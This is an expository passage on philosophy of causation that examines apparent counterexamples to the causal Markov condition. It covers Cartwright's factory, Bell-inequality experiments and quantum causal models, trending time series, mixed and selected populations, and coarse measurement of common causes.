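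The brick is a weaker example than the atom. A brick's breaking point probably depends on flaws in the clay and the exact angle of impact, and classical physics does not describe processes that combine chancy dynamics with conservation laws. Quantum mechanics does, at least on some interpretations, but the correlations John Bell studied raise further difficulties there.

### Is there an event in between?

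Hausman and Woodward suggested that Cartwright had left out a step. On their account, running the factory causes the process to "fire" with probability .8, and the firing produces both substances. Both substances always appear if the process fires and neither appears if it does not, so the firing screens off one from the other. According to *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (Gebharter and Retzlaff, 2018), Cartwright replied that she had never assumed such an intermediate cause. In her example, the factory causes both substances directly, with one probability for the pair.

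Cartwright is entitled to stipulate this, but the stipulation is harder to maintain than it looks. In Gebharter and Retzlaff's version, the two substances end up in separate storage tanks. The reaction must happen before they get there, and whether it happened screens off the contents of one tank from the contents of the other. Any factory that an engineer might build to Cartwright's specification would also have an intermediate common cause. For example, if a valve were connected to a radioactive source so that it opened on 80 per cent of days, the opening of the valve would be that cause.

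Ordinary chemistry doesn't provide a counterexample either, even if each molecule reacts by chance. Suppose a batch contains 10²⁰ molecules and each one splits into a product and a by-product with probability .8. The yield then varies from batch to batch by only about one part in twenty billion. As far as any instrument could measure, the amounts of both substances are constant given the inputs, and constants satisfy the condition. Cartwright's factory is a counterexample only if chance acts on the whole batch at once, with no earlier trigger.

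A defender of the condition could instead postulate a hidden common cause alongside the factory. Schurz objects that a second common cause should keep the two effects correlated even when the factory is idle, but they are then independent, since neither occurs. Gebharter and Retzlaff find this persuasive, though they concede that the hidden cause's influence could vanish in a finely tuned case. Fine tuning seems unnecessary, however, since a contaminated batch of ingredients affects the output only on days when the factory runs. Cartwright's stipulation that the process is irreducibly chancy, rather than Schurz's argument, rules out hidden causes.

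### One event or two?

So the supposed violation has to occur in the reaction itself, when a compound splits into the chemical and the pollutant. One can reply that this is a single event under two descriptions. The condition concerns distinct variables, and if the formation of the chemical is the same event as the formation of the pollutant, no correlation remains for a cause to screen off. Likewise, the weights of the brick's two pieces are a single fact about where it broke. This reply is consistent with someone pouring the chemical into its tank without the pollutant appearing in the other, because the tanks' contents are distinct and come after the split.

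It is hard to say when two events are really one. *The Common Cause Principle* (Arntzenius 1993) describes an object with four possible states arranged in a circle. Each second it stays where it is or moves to the next state, with equal probability. The object has property A when it is in state 2 or 3, and property B when it is in state 2 or 4. If it starts in state 1, then one second later it is either still in state 1, with neither property, or in state 2, with both. Given this starting state, A and B each have probability ½, and they occur together with probability ½ rather than the ¼ that independence would require. The starting state includes everything relevant in the object's past, so nothing earlier screens off A from B.

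A and B can count as distinct properties even though they overlap, because neither entails the other and they are independent once the object has settled into its long-run pattern, with probability ¼ for each state. Arntzenius adds that one can build a similar case from less contrived properties, such as being in the top half of a box and being in its left half.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why overlap is a poor test of whether two events are distinct. If two regions of a dartboard nearly coincide, hits on them are correlated, and we would not look for a common cause. But we can represent any system that works by chance as a dartboard, with points for its possible outcomes and area for probability. Any two positively correlated events will then overlap more than they would if they were independent. If overlap were enough to make events indistinct, the condition would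 never require a causal explanation for a correlation.

Hausman and Woodward's idea of intervention suggests a better test, on which two variables are distinct if and only if each can be set separately. They argue that nobody could intervene separately on the two effects in the factory. By this test, the formation of the chemical and the formation of the pollutant are not distinct, but the contents of the two tanks are. The rest of their defence of the condition for indeterministic systems repeats the barometer argument, with chance variation in place of leaks.

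On this view, the factory's two effects count as distinct only if somebody can set them separately, and if somebody can, we should expect a reaction, a valve or some other event between the factory and the effects. This is a good guide to how chemical plants work. But as an argument against Cartwright, it assumes both that distinct effects must be separately settable and that chance variation must behave like an intervention, and she accepts neither claim.

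### Changing the theory instead

Some philosophers accept the counterexamples and amend the theory. In *Interactive Causes* (2017), Schurz treats indeterministic decay as the major counterexample to screening off by common causes, and weakens the condition to allow for it. Under the weaker condition, an interactive cause must still screen off its effects from each other when it is absent, but not necessarily when it is present.

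Gebharter and Retzlaff object that this leaves the remaining dependence unexplained, because a common cause that is held fixed cannot make its effects vary together. They keep the Markov condition and add a new kind of edge to the graph, a dashed double-headed arrow, to represent a non-causal dependence that appears when the common cause occurs. This dependence comes from a chemical or conservation law that governs how quantities or parts are distributed.

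They illustrate the idea with a rich uncle whose will leaves four million dollars to his nephew and six million to his niece. After he dies, a coin toss decides whether anyone carries out the will. The two inheritances are correlated given his death. But this example counts against their view, because the toss result is an intermediate common cause that screens off one inheritance from the other, so no new kind of edge is needed.

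Their proposal suits the decaying atom better. The dashed arrow also obeys the same rules as an arrow for a hidden common cause, so search methods that allow for hidden causes, such as FCI, should still apply. But these methods cannot distinguish the two cases. A double-headed arrow in FCI's output would then mean either that the variables share an unmeasured cause or that a known cause produces them together by chance, and a researcher would not know whether there was a hidden cause left to find.

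### Screening-off events that always exist on paper

In 1999 Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó, the founders of what San Pedro and Suárez call the Budapest school, proved that any finite set of correlations has screening-off events in some larger probability space. The larger space adds new events without changing the probabilities of the old ones, and the new events meet all four of Reichenbach's conditions. This result might seem to settle the matter in Reichenbach's favour.

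Suppose two events A and B each happen on half of all days. Both happen on 40 per cent of days, and neither happens on another 40 per cent. Every evening, after the outcome is known, a clerk uses a random number to decide whether to stamp the day's record, with probability .984 if both events happened, .5 if only one did and .016 if neither did. Among the stamped days, A and B each have probability .887 and occur together with probability .787, which is .887 × .887, so they are independent. Among the unstamped days, each has probability .113, and they are also independent. The stamp therefore satisfies Reichenbach's four conditions, although it comes after A and B and affects neither.

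The clerk's random number divides each kind of day into portions of whatever size the conditions require. A finely divisible space, such as that of a point chosen at random on a line, contains screening-off events for all its correlations without any extension. A probability space does not specify when an event occurs or what it influences, so the theorem cannot show that any of these events is a cause. San Pedro and Suárez add that a space can have many extensions with different screening-off events, and the theorem does not determine which of them, if any, corresponds to something physical.

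The theorem helps even less with the factory. By the argument from p = p × p, a screening-off event must make the chemical either certain or impossible, and so must the event's absence. The event therefore coincides with the production of the chemical, except perhaps in cases of probability zero. Unless the process was in fact deterministic, the event added to the enlarged space is just the effect under another name.

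The theorem does affect how Reichenbach's principle can be tested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is unfalsifiable if anything that meets his four conditions counts as a common cause, because one can always appeal to a hidden event. Anyone who wants to refute it has to add requirements, for instance about where and when the cause occurs. San Pedro and Suárez still recommend searching for screening-off causes as a rule of thumb. This is reasonable because such searches have often succeeded, not because of the theorem, which would hold even if they always failed.

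### Does the factory have to exist?

Glymour's main reply to Cartwright is that her factory is "nowhere". He writes that one could refute the special theory of relativity in the same way, by imagining a massive object that accelerates past the speed of light, or refute the claim that rabbits lack opposable thumbs by imagining a rabbit that has them. He renews the challenge to produce a real violation, and suggests trying light bulbs, batteries or household chemicals. Apparent violations are easy to produce, for example by ignoring a common cause or lumping together different values of a variable, but he thinks they disappear once the investigator takes account of what was done.

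Glymour admits one awkward class of systems, those with hysteresis, whose present state, as we describe it, does not screen off their past. A magnet's response to a field, for example, depends on its earlier magnetisation. He says that in such cases we infer that our description of the state is incomplete. This inference is usually good physics, but if we made it every time screening off failed, no real factory could count against the condition either.

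Whether an imagined case can refute the condition depends on what kind of claim the condition is. If it is part of what "cause" means, a coherent story in which it fails refutes it, even if no one could build the factory. Hausman and Woodward's argument from the idea of manipulation is open to this objection, and their best reply is that the story is incoherent because it describes one event as two. If the condition is a generalisation about the systems that scientists study, as Spirtes and colleagues mostly treat it, only real systems can be counterexamples.

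Glymour thinks the generalisation is the more important claim, and doubts that anyone knows what the concept of causation contains. For all he knows, infants are born with a tacit understanding of causes that includes the condition. Gebharter and Retzlaff answer that no scientific evidence excludes large-scale common causes that fail to screen off, and that a general theory of causation should be able to handle them. That is a fair demand on a theory of what causation is, but it gives a researcher analysing a survey or a chemical plant little reason to expect such causes in the data, because chance would have to act on both effects at once, with no intermediate event that reflects the outcome.

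## Do quantum correlations violate the condition?

Cartwright's factory is imaginary, but physicists have built devices whose outputs are correlated in a way that no ordinary common cause can explain. The devices use entangled particles, which are prepared together so that quantum theory gives a definite state to the pair but not to either particle on its own. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that the correlations conflict with assumptions that amount to a causal graph plus the causal Markov condition. Anyone who accepts the correlations therefore has to change the graph or the condition.

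### Two boxes and a source

Two boxes stand far apart, with a source between them. On each run, the source sends a particle to each box. Each box then receives a random bit, called its setting, which selects which of two properties of the particle it measures. The box gives an outcome of +1 or −1. After many runs, the experimenters compare the two boxes' records.

Let A and B be the settings of the left and right boxes and X and Y their outcomes. Let λ stand for everything in the shared past that affects both outcomes, such as the exact state of the source. The natural causal graph is

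A → X ← λ → Y ← B

No arrow connects the two sides, because the boxes are so far apart that not even light could carry information about one setting to the other box before that box gives its outcome. Random number generators choose A and B, so no arrows point into them.

The causal Markov condition for this graph requires that:

- A, B and λ are independent of one another;
- X is independent of B and Y, given A and λ;
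- Y is independent of A and X, given B and λ.

The outcomes can still be a matter of chance, provided that chance operates separately at each box, as it did for the two actors.

### Why the classical limit is 2

Bell's original inequality relied on idealisations such as perfect correlation, which no experiment achieves. In 1969 Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt derived a version that physicists could test, known as the CHSH inequality. Let E(a, b) be the average of X × Y on runs with settings a and b. It is +1 if the outcomes always agree and −1 if they always disagree. The inequality concerns the sum

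S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1)

To derive the limit, hold λ fixed. Let x₀ and x₁ be the averages of X for the two left settings, and y₀ and y₁ the averages of Y for the two right settings. Since λ and the settings screen off X from Y, the average of the product is the product of the averages. For this value of λ, the sum is therefore

x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁)

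All four averages lie between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most |y₀ + y₁| + |y₀ − y₁|. This sum is twice the larger of |y₀| and |y₁|, so it is at most 2. The reason is easier to see in the case that *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) works through, where λ and the settings determine the outcomes. Then y₀ and y₁ are each +1 or −1, so one of y₀ + y₁ and y₀ − y₁ is 0 and the other is 2 or −2.

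The last step is to average over λ, which has the same distribution in all four groups of runs because it is independent of the settings. S is then an average of numbers that are never above 2, so it cannot be above 2. Boxes that always output +1 reach this limit, since 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Quantum theory predicts a higher value. For a suitable entangled pair, E is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the two boxes measure. Suppose the left box measures at 0° or 90° and the right box at 45° or −45°. The directions differ by 45° in three of the four combinations, which gives E = .707, and by 135° in the fourth, which gives E = −.707. S is therefore 4 × .707, or about 2.83, which is the most that quantum theory allows.

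But no one can use the boxes to send messages. Each outcome on its own is +1 on half the runs, whatever the settings are, so the person at one box sees nothing that depends on the other box's setting. The correlation appears only when the two records are compared.

### What the experiments found

For decades, every test left a way for classical devices to produce the results. If the boxes are too close together, one could in principle respond to the other's setting. If the detectors miss many particles, the recorded runs could exceed the limit even though the full set of runs would not.

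Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, reported the first test to close both loopholes. They entangled two electrons in diamond chips 1.3 kilometres apart and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. But they obtained only 245 runs in 220 hours, and the probability that a classical system would produce a violation at least as large was .039.

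Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023) removed the statistical doubt in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*. They placed two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and connected them by an aluminium waveguide, cooled over its whole length to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero. Each side generated a random bit, set its measurement accordingly and read out its circuit within the time light needs to cover that distance, about 100 nanoseconds. The researchers counted every run, so they did not select favourable ones, and their statistics allowed for devices whose behaviour depends on earlier runs. In more than a million runs they found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033. The value is well below 2.83 because the entanglement and the readout were imperfect, but a classical system would reach a value this high with a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

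Distance does not seem to matter. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Time-Energy Entangled Photons* (2026) reports a value 4.3 standard deviations above 2 for light sent through 10.2 kilometres of turbulent air.

### Changing the graph

One response is to keep the condition and add an arrow between the two sides, for example from A to Y. This gives up the principle that no influence travels faster than light. The best-developed theory of this kind is the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, in which particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave. A measurement on one side affects the wave, and through it the particle on the other side. The theory requires a fact about which measurement happens first, although according to relativity no experiment can reveal such a fact.

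A second response, superdeterminism, drops the assumption that the settings are independent of λ. If λ influences A and B, or shares a cause with them, its distribution can differ between the four groups of runs, and the averaging step fails. All the influences can then travel slower than light. But it is hard to believe that whatever prepares the particles also fixes the output of a random number generator, or the choices of the people some experimenters have used to pick the settings. Someone who accepted such links would also need a reason to think that the coin toss in a randomised trial is independent of the other causes of the outcome.

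A less obvious version of this response gives each correlation its own common cause. Bell's derivation uses a single λ for all four combinations of settings, and requiring a separate common cause for each correlation is a much weaker demand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such explanations exist, and in them each common cause can be independent of the settings for its own correlation, while the outcomes need not visibly depend on the distant settings.

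However, nobody can construct a separate common cause for each correlation if combinations of the causes must also be independent of combinations of the settings and the distant setting must make no difference once the common cause is given. The encyclopedia concludes that the correlations are not strictly empirical evidence against the common cause principle, because nobody can test these extra requirements without observing the causes. This conclusion is reasonable for Reichenbach's principle, which deals with one correlation at a time. It does not defend the causal Markov condition for the graph above, because one can combine the separate causes into a single λ, and the condition then imposes exactly those requirements.

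The remaining way to change the graph is to let the future influence the past, with an arrow from A to λ. The choice of setting would then affect the particles when they left the source, and through them the other outcome. Nothing would have to travel faster than light, but causes would not always precede their effects. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) points out that Bell's account of causation assumes the asymmetry between past and future rather than deriving it, and that a standard view traces the asymmetry to the low entropy of the early universe. If that view is right, it is at least an open question whether the asymmetry applies to single particles.

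The same paper also proposes, as an alternative, that the correlations are an artefact of selection. Conditioning on a collider makes its causes dependent, just as learning that the performance was cancelled made the two actors' illnesses dependent. The runs of a Bell experiment would be a selected part of a larger collection in which the outcomes are related to a third variable, and the selection would produce the correlation. The paper takes the correlations in the larger collection for granted, so much of the puzzle remains. It also acknowledges that the proposal is compatible with direct influences between the two sides.

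Hensen and colleagues counted only the runs in which a third laboratory, midway between the boxes, signalled that the electrons were entangled. The signal is a collider, since it depends on light from both sides, and selecting on it can correlate the two electrons. But they timed the signal so that the settings could not influence it. The selected electrons are therefore independent of the settings, and the limit of 2 still applies.

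### The fine-tuning theorem

All three changes to the graph share a drawback, which Wood and Spekkens (2012) identified in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*. They treated a Bell experiment as a problem of inferring a graph from independences.

A model with an influence between the sides can produce stronger correlations than quantum theory allows. In one such model, the source gives both boxes the same sign r on each run, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The left box outputs r. The right box also outputs r, unless both settings are 1, in which case it outputs −r. The outcomes agree for three combinations of settings and disagree for the fourth, so S = 4. If the right box also reverses its output at random on 14.6 per cent of runs, S falls to 2.83.

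The right box has to respond to A, so the graph has an arrow from A to Y. But Y is +1 on half the runs whatever A is, because r is +1 on half the runs. If r were +1 on 60 per cent of runs then, ignoring the mistakes, when B is 1, Y would be +1 on 60 per cent of runs if A is 0 and on 40 per cent if A is 1. Someone on the left could then send messages faster than light by choosing A. The model violates faithfulness because A's influence on Y is hidden only by the perfect balance of r, much as rainfall's two effects on irrigation cancelled only because they were exactly equal.

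Wood and Spekkens prove that every acyclic causal model of these correlations violates faithfulness. In the experiments, the settings are independent of each other, and each outcome is independent of the distant setting given the nearby one. Each outcome is therefore also independent of the distant setting when nothing is held fixed. The proof assumes faithfulness and uses these independences to rule out possible causal links one by one.

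1. A and B are independent, as are A and Y, and B and X. By faithfulness, none of these pairs has an arrow between them or a hidden common cause. The only possible links form a row, A – X – Y – B.
2. By the reasoning that FCI uses for four variables in a row, neither X nor Y causes the other, so they must have a hidden common cause.
3. If X caused A, the hidden common cause would correlate A with Y. So X does not cause A, and Y does not cause B.
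4. Each setting may still cause its outcome, share a hidden cause with it, or both. This leaves nine graphs, and in all of them S is at most 2.

But S exceeds 2, so no faithful graph explains the results. Faithfulness and the absence of signalling rule out influences between the two sides, which Bell excluded by relying on relativity. The theorem also covers superdeterminism and influences from the future, as long as the graph has no cycles. In each case the graph connects A to Y, and only a special choice of probabilities can keep this connection from making them dependent.

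Perfectly entangled pairs are a complication, because each outcome is also independent of its own setting. Wood and Spekkens regard this independence as an accident of one special state. If the entanglement is slightly less than perfect, each outcome depends on its own setting again, and the pairs still violate the inequality.

One can therefore keep the causal Markov condition for these experiments only by giving up faithfulness. How serious a loss that is depends on the general case for faithfulness, but the balance need not be a coincidence in an unfaithful theory. In the physicist Antony Valentini's version of de Broglie–Bohm theory, the particles have settled into an equilibrium, as a gas does, and the influences between the two sides cancel only in that state. This explains the balance, but it implies that small departures from equilibrium could in principle allow faster-than-light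 signals, which nobody has observed.

The result also exposes a weakness in constraint-based methods. Given data from a Bell experiment, such a method returns the graph Bell started from, which cannot produce the data if the causal Markov condition holds. If both boxes instead choose between the same two directions, 0° and 90°, the same independences hold, but the correlations satisfy the inequality, and an ordinary common cause can explain them. To distinguish the two experiments, a method would also have to use the strength of the correlations.

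This weakness also appears outside quantum physics. Suppose three variables are almost perfectly correlated. One hidden cause of all three could explain this, but three hidden causes that each affect a different pair could not. Yet neither graph entails any independences among the measured variables.

### Replacing the condition

The fourth response is to keep Bell's graph and give up the causal Markov condition, or at least its classical form. The entangled state that the source prepares cannot be the common cause, because it is the same on every run and a cause that never varies produces no correlation. As Wood and Spekkens stress, Bell's theorem is therefore a problem for people whether or not they believe in hidden variables.

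Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, look for a version of the condition that lets the source count as a common cause. They keep the first half of Reichenbach's principle, that correlations have causal explanations, and replace the second half, that common causes screen off the correlations they explain.

For ordinary variables, they derive the second half from the first as in Pearl and Verma's theorem, with a function and an independent error term for each effect. In the quantum version, the functions become unitary processes, which are the reversible changes that quantum theory assigns to isolated systems. The error terms become extra quantum systems, each of which can influence only one of the effects. Allen and colleagues prove that a source is a complete common cause in this sense if and only if

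ρ(left, right | source) = ρ(left | source) × ρ(right | source)

Here ρ is a matrix that describes how the systems on the left and right depend on the source. The equation has the same form as screening off, with matrices in place of probabilities. In the simplest case, it means the source consists of two parts, one going left and the other right. These parts can be entangled, so an entangled pair satisfies the quantum condition even though no variable in its past screens off the measurement outcomes from each other.

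The equation fails for some processes in which the input seems to be the complete common cause of the outputs. Suppose a device copies the two basic states of a particle, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11, but preserves the quantum relation between them. The device needs a second particle to write the copy on, and in quantum theory that particle also influences both outputs, even though it always starts in the same state. On one view, this is because even the fullest description of a quantum state is incomplete information. So the classical rule that one may leave out a cause that never varies does not carry over.

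For larger graphs, the quantum Markov condition requires the matrix for the whole system to be the product of one matrix for each node given its parents, and the product must be the same in any order. If all the systems behave classically, the matrices reduce to tables of probabilities and the condition becomes the ordinary one. No fine-tuning is necessary, because the graph has no link between the two sides that would need to be hidden.

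The derivation in this approach still assumes that causally unconnected systems are independent, so it faces the same charge of circularity as Pearl and Verma's theorem. Wood and Spekkens anticipated models of this kind and said that someone would have to show that the models offer a form of causal explanation and not just a "mathematical artifice". They added that if probabilities are degrees of belief, such models change the rules of inference as well as the physics.

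Researchers have also proposed more than one version of the quantum condition. According to *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026), Costa and Shrapnel proposed a similar factorisation in 2016. *Quantum causal models via QBism* (2018) proposes a condition that places the same constraints on common causes as on common effects. If that condition were correct, the quantum level would lack the difference between forks and colliders that the PC algorithm uses to orient arrows. *Cyclic quantum causal modelling with a graph separation theorem* (2025) extends the theory to graphs with feedback, where d-separation can fail even for classical variables.

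Other recent work examines how far the classical condition can be weakened. *Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario* (2026) lists four assumptions that cannot all be true if quantum theory is correct: classical causal explanation, the freedom of the settings, a causal order that respects relativity, and the absoluteness of observed events, meaning that an outcome someone observes has happened for everyone. Denying the last assumption is another way to respond to Bell, and it suits interpretations such as many-worlds, in which every outcome occurs in some branch of reality.

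The paper extends this analysis to the instrumental scenario, which resembles a drug trial in which some patients do not take the treatment they are assigned. A hidden factor may influence both who takes the drug and who recovers, and the drug may also affect recovery. Pearl had already found that the classical graph for such trials implies an inequality, which he regarded as a generalisation of Bell's.

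### What follows for ordinary variables

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines exempt some quantum systems from the condition. Their book, according to Wood and Spekkens, presents Bell's theorem as a choice between influences faster than light and correlations without a causal explanation. That leaves out superdeterminism and influences from the future, but either option is compatible with applying the condition to the large-scale systems that the book's methods deal with.

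Hausman and Woodward's test for distinct variables suggests another way to defend the condition. Experimenters can choose what to measure but not the result, so it seems that nobody can intervene on either outcome separately. If so, the two outcomes are not distinct by the test, and the condition does not apply to them. This reply is weaker here than it was for the factory. The outcomes leave records on two computers, and somebody could alter each record separately, so the records are distinct by the same test. In the factory, the reaction came before the contents of the tanks and screened them off from each other. Bell's theorem rules out any such event in the shared past of the two records, unless one changes the graph.

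Papineau accepts that quantum correlations are a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. His theory covers only quantities that deterministic laws govern. The measurement outcomes are not determined, so the theory gives no reason to expect screening off. He argues that causal inference survives because the correlations appear only under controlled conditions. Entangled particles normally interact with many other objects before anything could reveal their entanglement, and the results of those interactions are generally independent. Chancy large-scale systems therefore produce the same patterns of correlation as deterministic ones would.

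The experiments support him on how difficult the conditions are to achieve. Hensen and colleagues entangled their electrons about six times in every billion attempts. Ordinary variables are protected because a violation requires someone to keep the particles isolated and then amplify the result of measuring them, which does not happen by accident in a survey or a clinic. But their size does not protect them, since Storz and colleagues describe their circuits as a macroscopic quantum system, and the data in any Bell experiment are ordinary computer records.

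Violations would also be hard to notice if each box had only one setting, because an ordinary common cause could then explain any correlation between the outcomes. The conflict arises only when one compares four combinations of settings. Even when the condition is violated, the causal conclusions might not be far wrong. From the full data of a Bell experiment, FCI infers that the outcomes have a hidden common cause and that neither side influences the other. In a quantum causal model this graph is correct, and the mistake would be to expect the common cause to screen off the outcomes from each other.

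## Which correlations without a causal link come from the choice of variables and populations?

Surveys, medical records and price series often contain correlations between causally unconnected variables, usually because of how someone defined the variables or chose the cases. Critics count some of these as counterexamples to the causal Markov condition. The condition fails if the causal graph is correct, the variables and population are suitable, and the required independence is still missing. If the independence appears once someone adds a variable or looks at a different population, the mistake was in applying the condition. In a few cases it is unclear how to correct the variables or the population, which suggests a limit on where the condition applies.

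### Trends

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the best-known example, which he restated in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001). The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for about two centuries, each for its own reasons. Years with a high sea therefore tend to be years with dear bread, although neither causes the other and they share no cause. Sober uses eight years of figures:

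| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are above their averages in the last four years and below them in the first four. Each is high half the time, so if they were independent, they would be high together a quarter of the time. Instead, they are high together half the time. A longer record would show the same pattern, so the correlation is not due to the sample. Sober concludes that Reichenbach's principle is false, and that we should instead compare rival causal hypotheses by how probable each makes the data.

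Defenders of the principle disagree about whether sea levels and bread prices are correlated. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* compares two of their analyses. Kevin Hoover distinguishes associations, which are features of a sample, from correlations, which are features of the probability model behind it. On his view, Sober has found only an association, because no single probability model fits the figures. Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine. He points out that two quantities that are independent within each of two periods can be dependent when the periods are pooled. Steel concludes that one cannot apply the principle to trending data, but that the example is still a counterexample.

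Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what the probabilities describe. They might describe how a given year could turn out if history ran many times over. Bread price and sea level then each depend on their own value the previous year plus an error. If all the errors are independent, the graph consists of two separate chains, and the two variables are independent in any given year, as the condition requires. The probabilities might instead describe a year picked at random from the record. Bread price and sea level are then correlated, but the choice of year determines both and so screens off one from the other. The condition holds on either reading. It is violated only if we combine the frequencies from the second reading with the graph from the first.

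Papineau reaches a similar verdict from his own theory. The underlying laws would support a causal reading only if they connected features of the same year, but the equations for a trend connect each year's price with the previous year's. Arntzenius earlier noted that the price and the sea level at one time plausibly screen off the later price from the later sea level, although we would not call the pair a common cause.

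San Pedro also proposes treating the date itself as the screening-off event. In Sober's figures, both values are certain to be high in the later half of the period, so the correlation disappears once we condition on the half. San Pedro admits to not seeing how a date could be a cause, and suggests that the correlation is purely formal. Reichenbach wanted causes for improbable coincidences, and it is not improbable that two rising quantities are high at the same time. That seems right, but splitting the record in half removes the correlation only between the crude events "high" and "low". Within the last four years the correlation between the actual figures is still .96. To remove it completely we would have to hold the exact year fixed, which leaves only one observation per year and nothing to correlate.

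Statisticians usually compare changes instead of levels. The two levels in Sober's table correlate at .99, but their year-to-year changes correlate at .47, which could easily be chance with only seven changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that this kind of defence excludes too much. A common version requires each observation to be an independent draw from a stable distribution. But illnesses last more than a day, so the theatre troupe's nights are not independent draws, and the defence would exclude Reichenbach's own example. The requirement is probably stronger than necessary. If a quantity fluctuates around a stable average, a long record gives the right frequencies even though each value resembles the last. Sea levels and bread prices had no stable average over those two centuries. The actors' rates of illness would lack one only if something about both actors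 changed steadily, for instance if they became immune to more and more infections during the tour.

The debate is not settled. Sober argues that even a weaker principle, which avoids the bread example, fails for reasons from evolutionary biology, where similar traits may descend from a common ancestor or evolve separately. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with attempts to show it has no practical consequences, and proposes a revised principle. Counterexamples based on trends, though, seem to misapply the causal Markov condition. A practical difficulty remains, because history runs only once and a researcher has to judge from that single record whether the errors in two series are independent.

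### Mixed populations

Steel's point about pooling does not depend on time. Suppose that in one town 90 per cent of houses have slate roofs and 90 per cent have cable television, and in another town 10 per cent have each. Within each town the two features are independent. If we pool equal numbers of houses from both towns, the proportion of houses with both is .5 × .9² + .5 × .1², or .41. Half of all the houses have slate roofs and half have cable, so independence would give .25.

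Reichenbach's formula gives the same excess of .16 for a common cause that is present half the time, since .5 × .5 × .8 × .8 = .16. A mixture and a common cause follow the same arithmetic and differ in whether the label that divides the cases stands for a cause.

There is a fair case that the town is a common cause of a house's roof and its television. If a family had built its house in the other town, it would probably have ended up with a different roof and different television. Once we add the town to the graph, the condition holds. But the town stands for two unrelated facts, that there is a slate quarry nearby and that a cable company chose to do business there. Across several hundred towns, the correlation would vanish. With only two towns, it reflects a single coincidence, however many houses we measure.

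Mixing groups is therefore also a misapplication. If the groups are known, it is easy to correct by analysing them separately or including the group as a variable. If they are unknown, the pooled data look exactly as they would if there were a hidden common cause.

### Selected populations

Hospital records are the standard example of selection. Suppose that 10 per cent of people have diabetes and 10 per cent have gallstones, independently. Each disease sends half of the people who have it to hospital, and other complaints send 5 per cent of everyone there, all independently. The chance of being in hospital is then .05 for someone with neither disease, .525 for someone with one of them and .7625 for someone with both.

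Of the diabetic patients in the hospital, 14 per cent have gallstones, compared with 54 per cent of the other patients. This correlation arises because being in hospital is a collider, like the cancelled performance in the troupe example, and the hospital's records include only people who were in hospital. A researcher with only those records might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects people from gallstones.

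Causal sufficiency does not rule out this kind of correlation, because it concerns omitted common causes and a hospital stay is a common effect. In the example, diabetes and gallstones form a causally sufficient set and neither causes the other, yet they are dependent among the hospital patients. The Causal Markov Condition therefore also requires that the cases not be selected by effects of the variables under study.

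In Papineau's example, weight and anxiety each raise blood pressure, so they are negatively correlated among people with the same blood pressure. The error terms behind weight and anxiety are independent in the whole population but not within that group, so on his theory the correlation is no evidence of a causal link. He also mentions a suggestion from a reader for the journal *Synthese* that adding the common effect to the study as a variable would expose the correlation as non-causal. This works only if the data include other values of that variable. For example, if every record comes from a hospital, the variable "in hospital" has the same value in every record.

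Applying the condition to a selected sample is a misapplication, since the condition holds in the population from which the patients came. Selection is also hard to rule out, because every dataset is selected to some degree. For example, surveys include only people who respond, and studies of old people include only those who survived to old age.

### Coarse categories and errors of measurement

Sometimes the data include the common cause only in a rough form. Suppose air pressure has four equally likely levels, at which the mercury drops with probability .1, .4, .6 and .9. At each level, a storm is as likely as a drop in the mercury, and the two are independent. Now suppose the records show only whether the pressure was at one of the two stormier levels or one of the two calmer ones.

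In the stormier pair, the mercury drops with probability (.6 + .9)/2, or .75, and a storm has the same probability. Screening off would require both to occur with probability .75², or .5625, but the actual figure is (.36 + .81)/2, or .585. A drop in the mercury still raises the probability of the more extreme of the two levels from .5 to .6, and this raises the probability of a storm from .75 to .78. The rough record removes about three-quarters of the overall dependence.

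Dividing a common cause into finer categories leaves less dependence between its effects within each category. Suppose that pressure varies continuously and the probability of each effect rises evenly with it from 0 to 1. If we divide the range into k equal categories, the joint probability of the two effects within each category exceeds the product of their probabilities by 1/(12k²). This is .021 for two categories and .0008 for ten. Detecting the dependence that remains with ten categories would take well over a hundred thousand cases. Rounding is therefore a serious problem for the yes/no variables common in surveys but a minor one for careful measurements. It also matters only for variables that have effects in the graph. If we round the severity of the storm but not the pressure, the pressure still screens off the severity from the mercury.

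Random measurement error has a similar effect. In the linear version of the barometer example, the correlation of .5 between the mercury and the storm falls to zero when the pressure is fixed. Suppose a weather station records the pressure with a random error whose variance is a tenth of the pressure's. If the station's reading is fixed instead, the mercury and the storm have a partial correlation of .08. This rises to .33 if the error varies as much as the pressure does. Given enough data, the PC algorithm would keep a line between the mercury and the storm in both cases.

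The usual defence of the condition covers both rounding and measurement error. The condition concerns the actual pressure, and the station's reading is an effect of that pressure, not a cause of storms. The recorded variables leave out the actual pressure, which is a common cause, so they are not causally sufficient. This answer is correct, but it makes causal sufficiency hard to satisfy, since researchers rarely have data on the causes themselves and instead use income in place of wealth, or test scores in place of knowledge.

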